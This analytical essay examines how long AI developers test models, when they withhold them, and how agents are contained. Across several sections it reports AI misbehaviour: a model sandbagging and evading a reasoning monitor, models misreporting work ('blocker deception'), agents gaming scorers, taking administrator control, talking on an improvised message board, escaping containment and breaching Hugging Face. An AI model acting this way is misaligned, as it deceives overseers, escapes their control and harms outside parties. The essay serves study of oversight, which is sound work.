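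OpenAI's own testers had noticed the problem before the full release, which weakens this defence. The quick correction also could not undo any harm HH had already done, and it depended on the flattery being absurd enough for users to mock in public. OpenAI made GG the default again even though it was flattering too, and even though Altman had been receiving strange emails since March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, and people who believed what the chatbot told them had little reason to complain.

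Public feedback does not reliably favour the safer model either. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it flattered them too much. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, users complained that the new model was too cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

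## How much time to allow for safety testing

Developers decide before every release how long to test, and each extra week delays revenue and gives rivals a chance to launch first. OpenAI could have built a test for flattery if it had delayed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o by a few weeks.

Capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by giving sound advice on growing a virus or by breaking into a practice computer. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people and programs try to get past the model's safeguards, and a prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Developers also invite outside organisations to run tests, because the staff who built a model may overlook its faults and usually want it to launch.

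A shorter testing period leaves less time to fix problems and check the fixes. Suppose a team needs four days to find a serious jailbreak, three to train the model against it and three to test the result. The team can finish one round in ten days, but if it has only seven, it will end with a fix that nobody has tested.

A short test can also make a model look less capable than it is, because the testers may not have found the right prompts or tools. OpenAI calls its capability results for GPT-6 Astra a lower bound for this reason. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the cap on computing in its tests changes the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can solve.

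Some safety questions take weeks to answer, however much a developer spends. To learn whether a chatbot helps novices do laboratory work, researchers have to give it to one group, withhold it from another and watch both do experiments in which cultures take days to grow. Developers use sets of written questions as a quicker substitute. On one set of 60, Astra scored 63.3%, below the experts' 80%, but it scores 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. The test alone can't show how many of the refused questions Astra could have answered correctly. OpenAI treats Astra as High risk in biology as a precaution, and says that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

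### GPT-4 and Bing Chat

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023, after about six months of safety work involving more than 50 outside experts. One tester later told the *Financial Times* that the team had discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing (article reposted in Goldbach, 2025, *Need Longer AI Testing Time*). At that pace, a test lasting a few weeks would have missed them.

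Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, opened Bing Chat to a first group of users on February 7, before the six months had ended. In March it confirmed that the chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4. Members of the public had therefore used the model for 35 days before OpenAI published its safety findings.

In long conversations the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted users and threatened some. It told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft wrote on February 15 that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. Two days later the company limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, and within days it began to relax those limits. The limits made the chatbot less useful, so Microsoft gave up some capability for safety, but only after the chatbot had embarrassed the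 company, which never withdrew the product.

More time might not have helped Microsoft much. It needed to test longer conversations and have someone act on complaints from the trial. A tester could have found the fault by keeping a conversation going for two hours, and in November 2022 a trial user had already complained on Microsoft's support forum about the chatbot's rude replies.

### One week for GPT-4o

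By May 2024 OpenAI had a written procedure for testing new models for catastrophic risks, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to use it. According to a *Washington Post* report reprinted in the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the launch said some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

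Nobody disputes that the tests were done within one week. A representative of the team responsible confirmed this and said he considered it enough time, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners. The allegation that the company would have launched whatever the tests found remains unconfirmed.

Some evidence counts against that allegation. In April the team and the company's leaders had agreed that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The plan let OpenAI keep its launch date without committing to the newest version. But it could work only if a week of testing was long enough to produce alarming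 results, and OpenAI had warned the members of the advisory group reviewing the results that they would also have little time.

Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and no catastrophe of the kind tested for is known to have followed. The tests did not cover the flattery that caused trouble a year later, so running them for longer would not have caught it. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February, said he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work before shipping dates. This is one person's account, but he gave it under his own name and it concerns more than one launch. The spokesperson said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

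### Days for o3

Nine months later, however, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that it had become less thorough, and that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models. Some of those testing o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025, had less than a week. The sources blamed competition from Google, Meta and xAI.

In a reply included in Goldbach's repost, OpenAI said that automated tests and other efficiencies had reduced its timeframes, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI thus confirms the reduction, but the figure of less than a week comes from anonymous sources. METR, one of the outside groups that tested o3, partly supports them, as it wrote at the release that it had worked in a relatively short time and with only simple tools.

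The sources also complained that OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by fine-tuning its models, but had done so only to a limited extent, with an older model. Fine-tuning here means training a model further on specialised material, such as virology data, to see how dangerous it could become. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* points out that the safety report for o3-mini gives a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for the method. It later used fine-tuning to estimate the worst that users could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI cites that launch as an example of outside assessors reviewing a developer's method, which requires less of them than repeating the work.

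The second complaint was that testers received checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training ends. OpenAI called the checkpoints "basically identical" to what it launched. But small changes can matter, as the update to GPT-4o showed less than two weeks after the article appeared. Testing a checkpoint gives good evidence of what a model knows, but weaker evidence of how the finished version will behave.

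### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders usually learn what safety testing a developer did from the system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. Developers have published some cards long after releasing the model. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024 and published its card 87 days later, on August 8.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025 and published a short model card 22 days later. It said that the first release was experimental and that it had already done safety testing. But anyone could use the experimental version, so the label made little difference to the risk. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025 without a model card, saying it was not a frontier model. That is a better reason if the model adds no dangerous capabilities, but without a card, readers have to take OpenAI's word for that.

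xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 and published its card on August 20, a delay of 42 days. It gave no public reason. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the release, and an adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. If he was right, xAI had results and did not publish them for six weeks.

When a developer publishes a model card late, customers and critics cannot find a weakness in the safety tests until the model is already in wide use. By then the developer also has more to lose by admitting one. A late card does not prove that the tests themselves were late.

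The disputed case of 2026 is GPT-5.4 Pro, for which outside researchers could find no separate safety results. OpenAI's "pro" models appear to run the ordinary model several times and pick the best attempt. For GPT-5, OpenAI said it had not repeated most of the tests on the pro version because the ordinary model's results were strong proxies. It made an exception for biology, because extra attempts can raise scores and the model was already near a danger threshold. The same reasoning would apply to any later model close to a threshold. OpenAI may have run such tests on GPT-5.4 Pro privately, but outsiders cannot check.

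A card can also be published on time but unfinished. OpenAI published Astra's card on the day of release, September 3, 2026. On September 22 it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests that it had configured incorrectly.

### Three days with Astra

Astra's card gives an unusually frank account of how little time outside testers had. Apollo Research had three days in total, but it had fast access to a near-final version whose reasoning it could read for only two of them. Apollo discounted the low rates of misbehaviour it found because of this short window and the model's awareness of being tested.

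AISI also noted, in comments that OpenAI published, that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It could not complete its agentic tests of monitorability, in which a model works through a long task with tools while a monitor watches. It therefore made no claim about how well monitors would work on Astra overall. The agentic tests mattered most for this release because OpenAI's own results already showed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

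AISI's later findings give some idea of what a few more weeks would have added. In simulations AISI ran for the card, Astra sometimes attacked outside targets during a security exercise, and AISI was still investigating whether the model did so because it suspected a simulation. On September 28, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that in a new evaluation Astra attacked outside targets more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Customers choosing between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol before then did not have this comparison from AISI.

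One of AISI's estimates also changed. According to the card, Astra could solve 30.9-minute mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, a ratio of about 8.6. AISI later gave figures of 40 minutes and six minutes, a ratio of about 6.7. The two estimates may have used different sets of models or problems, but a developer that sets a precise limit on such a measure would need a more stable estimate than a hurried test can provide.

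OpenAI could have waited for AISI to finish testing, which would have delayed its most capable product by some weeks. Instead, it released Astra broadly and relied on safeguards such as its monitoring of outside use. These safeguards reduce the harm a missed fault can do, but they leave customers exposed while the testing continues.

### Tests before a company uses its own model

A release date is a poor deadline for addressing some risks, because staff may use a model for weeks before the public does. An agent with access to the company's code can do damage in that time. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models that reached Critical, the highest level. For models at High, the level below, the company had to reduce the risks before deployment.

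Companies have differed in when they complete outside safety tests. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, one answer was that these tests were complete before broad internal use of a model, and another was that they were complete only afterwards. A third was that outside tests for scheming, cyber-offence and awareness of being tested were done before broad internal use. The companies reported these practices themselves.

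Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before staff could use them widely as coding agents, followed by a period of restricted use. It paused work that did not meet the new safeguards. These measures hindered the company's own research, which depends on its best models.

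Restricted use works as a further test. OpenAI once paused internal use of a model when problems emerged, used the failures to build better tests, and then restored limited access. IT Brief New Zealand quotes OpenAI's conclusion that tests before deployment are essential but that "deployment reveals behaviors they miss." This is a reason to release a model in stages, but not to keep the first stage short, because OpenAI found the problems while few people had access and it could still stop.

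### Whether automation makes up for lost time

In 2025 OpenAI defended shorter testing mainly by pointing to automation. Its work on Astra provides better evidence for checking that argument than was available then.

Automation clearly helps when a test needs many repetitions. In its three days, Apollo had time for 10,000 runs, and Astra falsified data in 17 of them. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs, as it did with Sol, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983¹⁰⁰). Apollo also did 20,000 control runs in which it warned Astra about the harm false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing in those runs.

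Developers can also finish testing sooner by paying for more chips, if the runs are independent of each other. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class chips, counting only the computation for the model under attack. With 5,000 such chips running at once, that would take 40 hours. The automated searches found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then took steps to block. Four private red-teaming firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

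Other work has to happen in sequence. When OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, the model succeeded after 29 hours. Experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. More chips would have allowed more attempts in parallel, but the second stage could not begin until people had checked the first. Those 41 hours would have taken up more than half of Apollo's three days.

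Evaluators also need time to work out what the results mean. In one of OpenAI's monitoring tests, Astra seemed slightly better than Sol until staff read the records by hand and traced most of the misses to disagreements between the monitor and the grading program. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A program that counts successes will include those achieved by cheating unless someone has designed it to detect cheating. Automation can shorten this stage too. AISI has built software that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, and another tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

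A model that deliberately does badly on tests is a harder problem. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The experiment does not show that Astra would do this without being told to. But if a model did, running the same test another 10,000 times would only make a false result look more certain. More testing time would help only if testers used it to develop other methods.

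Outside testers are useful partly because they try things the developer has not thought of. In earlier work, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change its products, and others led it to train its classifiers further. AISI had found general-purpose jailbreaks through manual work and automated attacks, and OpenAI adjusted the test set-up as results came in. Testing of this kind needs enough time for the two sides to respond to each other and for the developer to fix what the testers find.

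OpenAI's argument therefore holds for repeating known tests on a model much like the last one. Astra was poorly suited to a short test because its ability to reason without writing had risen sharply and its cyber capabilities had reached a new level.

### Whether testing periods have become shorter

The reported periods run from six months for GPT-4 to one week for GPT-4o and three days for Apollo's work on Astra. They cover different kinds of work, so they can't be read as a single trend. The six months cover all of OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4 after training. The week covers one set of tests at OpenAI. The three days cover one outside group's access, within a longer testing programme that also involved AISI, security firms and OpenAI's own staff.

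The cases also reached the public in different ways. Journalists learned about GPT-4o and o3 because employees and testers complained, which they would have no reason to do about a launch with ample testing time. GPT-4's testing period may be an unusually long baseline, since OpenAI had no established set of tests for such a model and had to invent many of them. A smaller update that reuses existing tests should need less time.

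OpenAI acknowledged that it shortened its safety testing between 2023 and 2025, and credited automation, though it is uncertain by how much. In 2026, outside testers still had only very brief access to a model OpenAI considered its most capable, but one release isn't enough to tell whether such access has become more or less common. No comparable series of testing periods exists for Google, Anthropic or xAI, and delays in publishing system cards are a poor substitute because they don't show how long testing took.

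Developers could supply the missing data with little effort by listing in each system card the dates on which every outside tester gained and lost access. For Astra, OpenAI gave the length of Apollo's access but said only that AISI's time was limited.

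## Models held back from release

After testing a model, a developer sometimes withholds it from the public or limits what it releases. The developer may release a smaller version, give access only to selected customers or block certain functions. Any of these choices can reduce sales and let rivals catch up, but the developer can usually keep using the full model itself.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but released only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It then released larger versions in stages so that researchers could look for misuse at each size. The version with 355 million weights came out in May, the one with 774 million in August, and the full model on November 5, almost nine months after the announcement.

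By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full GPT-2 model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Other researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

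In August, two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size model, which had taken about $50,000 of cloud computing to train. It was available about ten weeks before OpenAI's, and no known wave of abuse followed. Either OpenAI had overestimated the danger, or the people it worried about weren't yet interested.

Critics called OpenAI's decision to withhold the larger versions of GPT-2 a publicity stunt. It did bring the company a lot of attention in a year when it was looking for investors. But OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to those versions and published findings that made its original warning look exaggerated, which is hard to explain as publicity. OpenAI lost little by withholding GPT-2, because it was not a product. When the company built GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and sold access to the model, so caution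 about publishing weights then also served its business.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, several months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30. In March 2023, Anthropic said it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude that month, saying that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

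The restraint therefore lasted about a year, and a rival's launch removed the main reason for it. Anthropic delayed a race between chatbots by a few months, if at all. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that the decision was commercially expensive and probably lost the company the lead among consumers. Nobody can reliably estimate the loss, since a Claude chatbot launched in 2022 might not have caught on as ChatGPT did. Anthropic later grew by selling mainly to businesses. By November 2026 it was days away from listing its shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

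A sceptic could reply that Anthropic was a small research company in 2022, without the staff or servers for a mass-market product, and that it gave its reasons publicly only afterwards. The studies Anthropic released that year on how to train and attack assistants of this kind partly answer this objection. They show that it was using such models for safety research, although the same research also made Claude a better product.

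### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced working exploits 181 times, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so twice in several hundred attempts.

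Anthropic gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similarly capable tool. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use for this work. It said it would release models of this class more widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs, and it began doing so in June, about two months later.

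Two months was little time for the partners to repair the world's software, and a rival caught up with Mythos even sooner. In AISI's tests, Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out later in April, also completed it. OpenAI released that model widely and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse.

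AISI's result is also the best evidence that the danger was real and not just marketing. The security company AISLE showed that small, freely available models could spot some of the same flaws, but it had given them the relevant piece of code. Searching a whole operating system and then writing a working attack is much harder.

A shortage of computing power is a more plausible second motive. In a draft announcement that leaked in March, Anthropic described the model as very expensive to run and said it wanted to make it more efficient before any general release. It charged partners five times the price of Opus 4.6 once their free use ran out. A company that can't serve everyone has a reason to start with a small group, regardless of what the model can do. However, Anthropic chose partners largely by the software they maintain rather than rationing access by price alone, as one would expect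 if its concern about hacking was genuine.

The partners benefited because they could repair their own products first. Several of them, including Amazon and Google, were investors in Anthropic. Smaller companies without access had to wait. But billions of people use the partners' software, and repairing a browser, for example, protects its users. Anthropic's staff also benefited, because they had been using an early version of Mythos since late February.

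### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026, when it found that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is at this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

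OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two unreported flaws during the test. Working with experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra met the threshold.

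By then OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for customers it has approved for security work.

For everyone else, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers, programs that look for them. OpenAI reports that, in tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The classifiers and the monitoring of suspicious accounts are meant to stop repeated attempts, so the restriction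 depends on them as much as on the refusals.

OpenAI accepted some commercial cost, warning customers that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, even when it had no obvious connection to security. If the monitor halts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through a customer's own software simply stops.

The staged launch is weaker evidence of caution than the limits on hacking. OpenAI began with a limited set of organisations and promised access to all paying users within days. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month got the model one day after the launch. The price of a subscription is a poor guide to whether someone is a hacker, so this order probably had more to do with computing capacity and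 revenue. Those factors do less to explain why access to the cyber functions requires separate approval.

OpenAI has since tightened these limits. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, it limited the version with fewer cyber refusals to a smaller group, approved separately under a programme called Daybreak Red, according to the system card as quoted by thezvi. The delay to Astra as a whole lasted weeks, but its strongest functions were still restricted, and more tightly, two and a half months after the launch.

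### What the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found

Between those two releases, OpenAI built a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it did not sell at all. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October 2026. On September 28 it said it had dropped the release because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards.

The tests exposed two faults. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond its assigned task, continuing without the user's permission and using outside tools when that was unsafe. It also misreported its work more often than its predecessor, for example by not accurately disclosing what it had or had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

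Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was also less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. For example, an agent repairing a company's database may find that it lacks a password. A lazy agent would give up, while a good one would stop and ask. A persistent one may find the password in somebody's files and carry on, and it will complete more tasks than either. Training that rewards finished tasks can therefore make a model both more persistent and less careful about permission.

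OpenAI published no figures for these tests, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was slightly or dangerously worse than GPT-6 Astra. Jain's phrase "didn't quite" suggests a smaller difference than some headlines did. GPT-6 Astra, the model it had to match, had also set a high standard. In one of OpenAI's tests, it never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal to let it take an action.

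Even so, this is the clearest known case of OpenAI keeping its promise to block launches over problems such as deception. It made that promise after an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

### What replaced it

OpenAI gave up the extra sales that a stronger Astra would have brought, but it still had new models to sell. On September 29, one day after the announcement, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's price. GPT-6.1 Terra, for fast work on a computer, followed on October 26. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale throughout.

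OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it was not clear that one of the earlier model's faults had been fixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as thezvi quotes it, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The card has a section on this fault, under the name "blocker deception". For instance, an agent that could not run half of its checks might report that the job was done without mentioning the missed checks.

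This closely resembles one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have greatly reduced the problem between the two models, and omitting an obstacle is less serious than inventing a result. Without figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can check either possibility. Even so, OpenAI held back a model in September partly because it reported less honestly on its work than GPT-6 Astra, and in November it released another model that also did.

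OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to jailbreak, so it adjusted what they refuse before release, which thezvi says partly solved the problem. He thinks the similar alignment scores may hide a decline, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and he expects such awareness to make tests more misleading.

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. By November, thezvi notes, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was level with GPT-6.2 Astra on a broad capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, on which Anthropic had previously trailed. The delay does not explain all of this, since Anthropic had already been growing quickly. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI claimed to beat the strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. But the 50-day delay was long enough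 for OpenAI to lose whatever lead it had on Epoch AI's index.

### Other reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had reasons to look careful that September, when another incident with a new model would have done it serious harm. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Sam Altman had just called for slower AI development. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

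These pressures probably made the decision easier, but they don't make the test results false. The announcement was also poor publicity. It came the day before OpenAI's developer conference and produced headlines such as *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). A company that wanted only to look responsible could have announced a delay for further testing without mentioning deception.

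The decision may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it seemed. A few days earlier, OpenAI had paused training and most testing of its most capable models after an agent got round a block on internet access. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved, but if the pause covered it, OpenAI probably could not have retrained and tested it in time for October. In that case, OpenAI could realistically only release the model with its faults or not release it that month. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol was also ready, and a developer gives up less by withholding an expensive model when a new one can do most of the same work. There is no published evidence that OpenAI lacked the chips to serve GPT-6.1 Astra, and no outside partners are known to have received it, so neither of those suspicions about Mythos has much force here.

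### Use inside the company

A developer that withholds a model from the public can still be harmed by it when using it internally. Anthropic used the first Claude for research for about a year, and its staff had access to Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the announcement. OpenAI used Astra internally before its release, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the protections it added for that use, such as stricter isolation, encryption of the saved model, and monitoring of everything the model did, including its reasoning.

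This arrangement makes sense for a model whose main danger is criminal use, because a company's staff are easier to supervise than millions of customers, but it makes less sense for a model that misreports its own work. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, that a model doing AI research could alter test results or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Such work might look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, but it could weaken the safety measures for later models. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were of this kind, and OpenAI's own researchers would be most exposed to them.

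According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI planned to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and give it more reinforcement learning, as the basis for later GPT-6 models. That is a sensible way to avoid wasting an expensive training run. The extra training could remove the faults, but it could also teach the model to hide them if it penalises only the misreporting that graders notice. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-6.2 Astra came from this model, or whether its staff used GPT-6.1 Astra for their own work in the meantime.

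## Internet access and containment for agents in training

A model that its developer never releases can still harm outsiders if it gets onto the internet during training or testing. Developers train agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools) by letting them practise with browsers, command lines and software downloads. Broad access makes the practice realistic because the agents encounter current websites and real errors. A developer that isolates its agents has to build copies of everything they might need, and the agents may learn habits that work only on those copies.

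Monitoring the agents also takes computing power, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts at roughly 20% of that used for the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. If inference makes up 70% of a training run's computing, monitoring adds about 14% to the run's total.

Isolation can also make agents behave worse. On May 8, 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, but blocked its internet access. The agent could not do the task honestly, so it spent a long time looking for ways to get around the restriction. Many tasks become impossible offline unless somebody adapts them, and an agent with an impossible task has more reason to test its containment.

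### What was in place in July 2026

Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

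Each agent ran in its own container, a walled-off software environment, with no direct route to the internet. Depending on the task, some agents elsewhere in the research system could read web pages through a controlled cache, and many could install software from a shared internal server. In its technical report on the incident, published on August 26, OpenAI describes these controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

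For the test, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also ran without two safeguards that customers get: a system prompt that tells the model to stay within bounds, and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in these tests either.

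The need to measure a model's full ability justifies removing safeguards that block its actions, but it does not justify going without monitors, since a monitor that only alerts staff does not lower the model's score. OpenAI later combined full measurement with monitoring when it ran GPT-6 Astra on simulated versions of the hardest ExploitGym tasks with its safeguards set to observe without blocking. The company had already been monitoring some of its work, but it had concentrated on internal use and the training runs it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

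The missing safeguards would probably have helped a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production system prompt and the software around the model could cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of their previous rate. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run the company tried it on. OpenAI ran both tests itself on a failure it had already studied, so the results may not carry over to a new kind of attack.

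### Warnings before the breach

On May 12 an agent in a training run left a note on the shared software server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By May 26 agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around then an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. Training continued, and the research model learned while the message board and the route to the internet were both open.

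On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Late on July 4 the agents' activity caused the server to fail, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it.

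OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, closed the weaknesses it had found and reported one of them to the software's maker. It resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight Universal Time on July 8.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The June decision is easier to defend than the July one. Network scanning by agents in a hacking test can look like the test working as intended. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see the significance of the message board in early July. But by July 5, staff knew that agents had taken over a server outside their task.

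At that point OpenAI repaired the faults it knew about and restarted the cyber evaluations. The agents found another fault within a day. OpenAI could have kept the evaluations off until someone had checked the whole environment for other ways out, which would have delayed one kind of test by days or perhaps weeks.

Almost all of this history comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the events were presented. METR agreed to exclude the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation from its review, so no independent reviewer has published an assessment of why staff let the tests continue.

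### The attack and who noticed it

Between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. According to Fortune (2026), they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' readable reasoning. Without that reasoning, it would have been much harder to work out why the agents acted as they did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was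 outside their assignment.

The two reports disagree somewhat about the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for the test's solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had been unable to do their tasks honestly. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the test's 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

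Training had encouraged agents to get round restrictions. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent found it could take administrator control of the machine, changed the time and earned the reward. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Loose containment was therefore dangerous even before any agent escaped, because it let agents earn rewards for this behaviour.

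Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, five days before OpenAI identified its own models as responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its data was affected.

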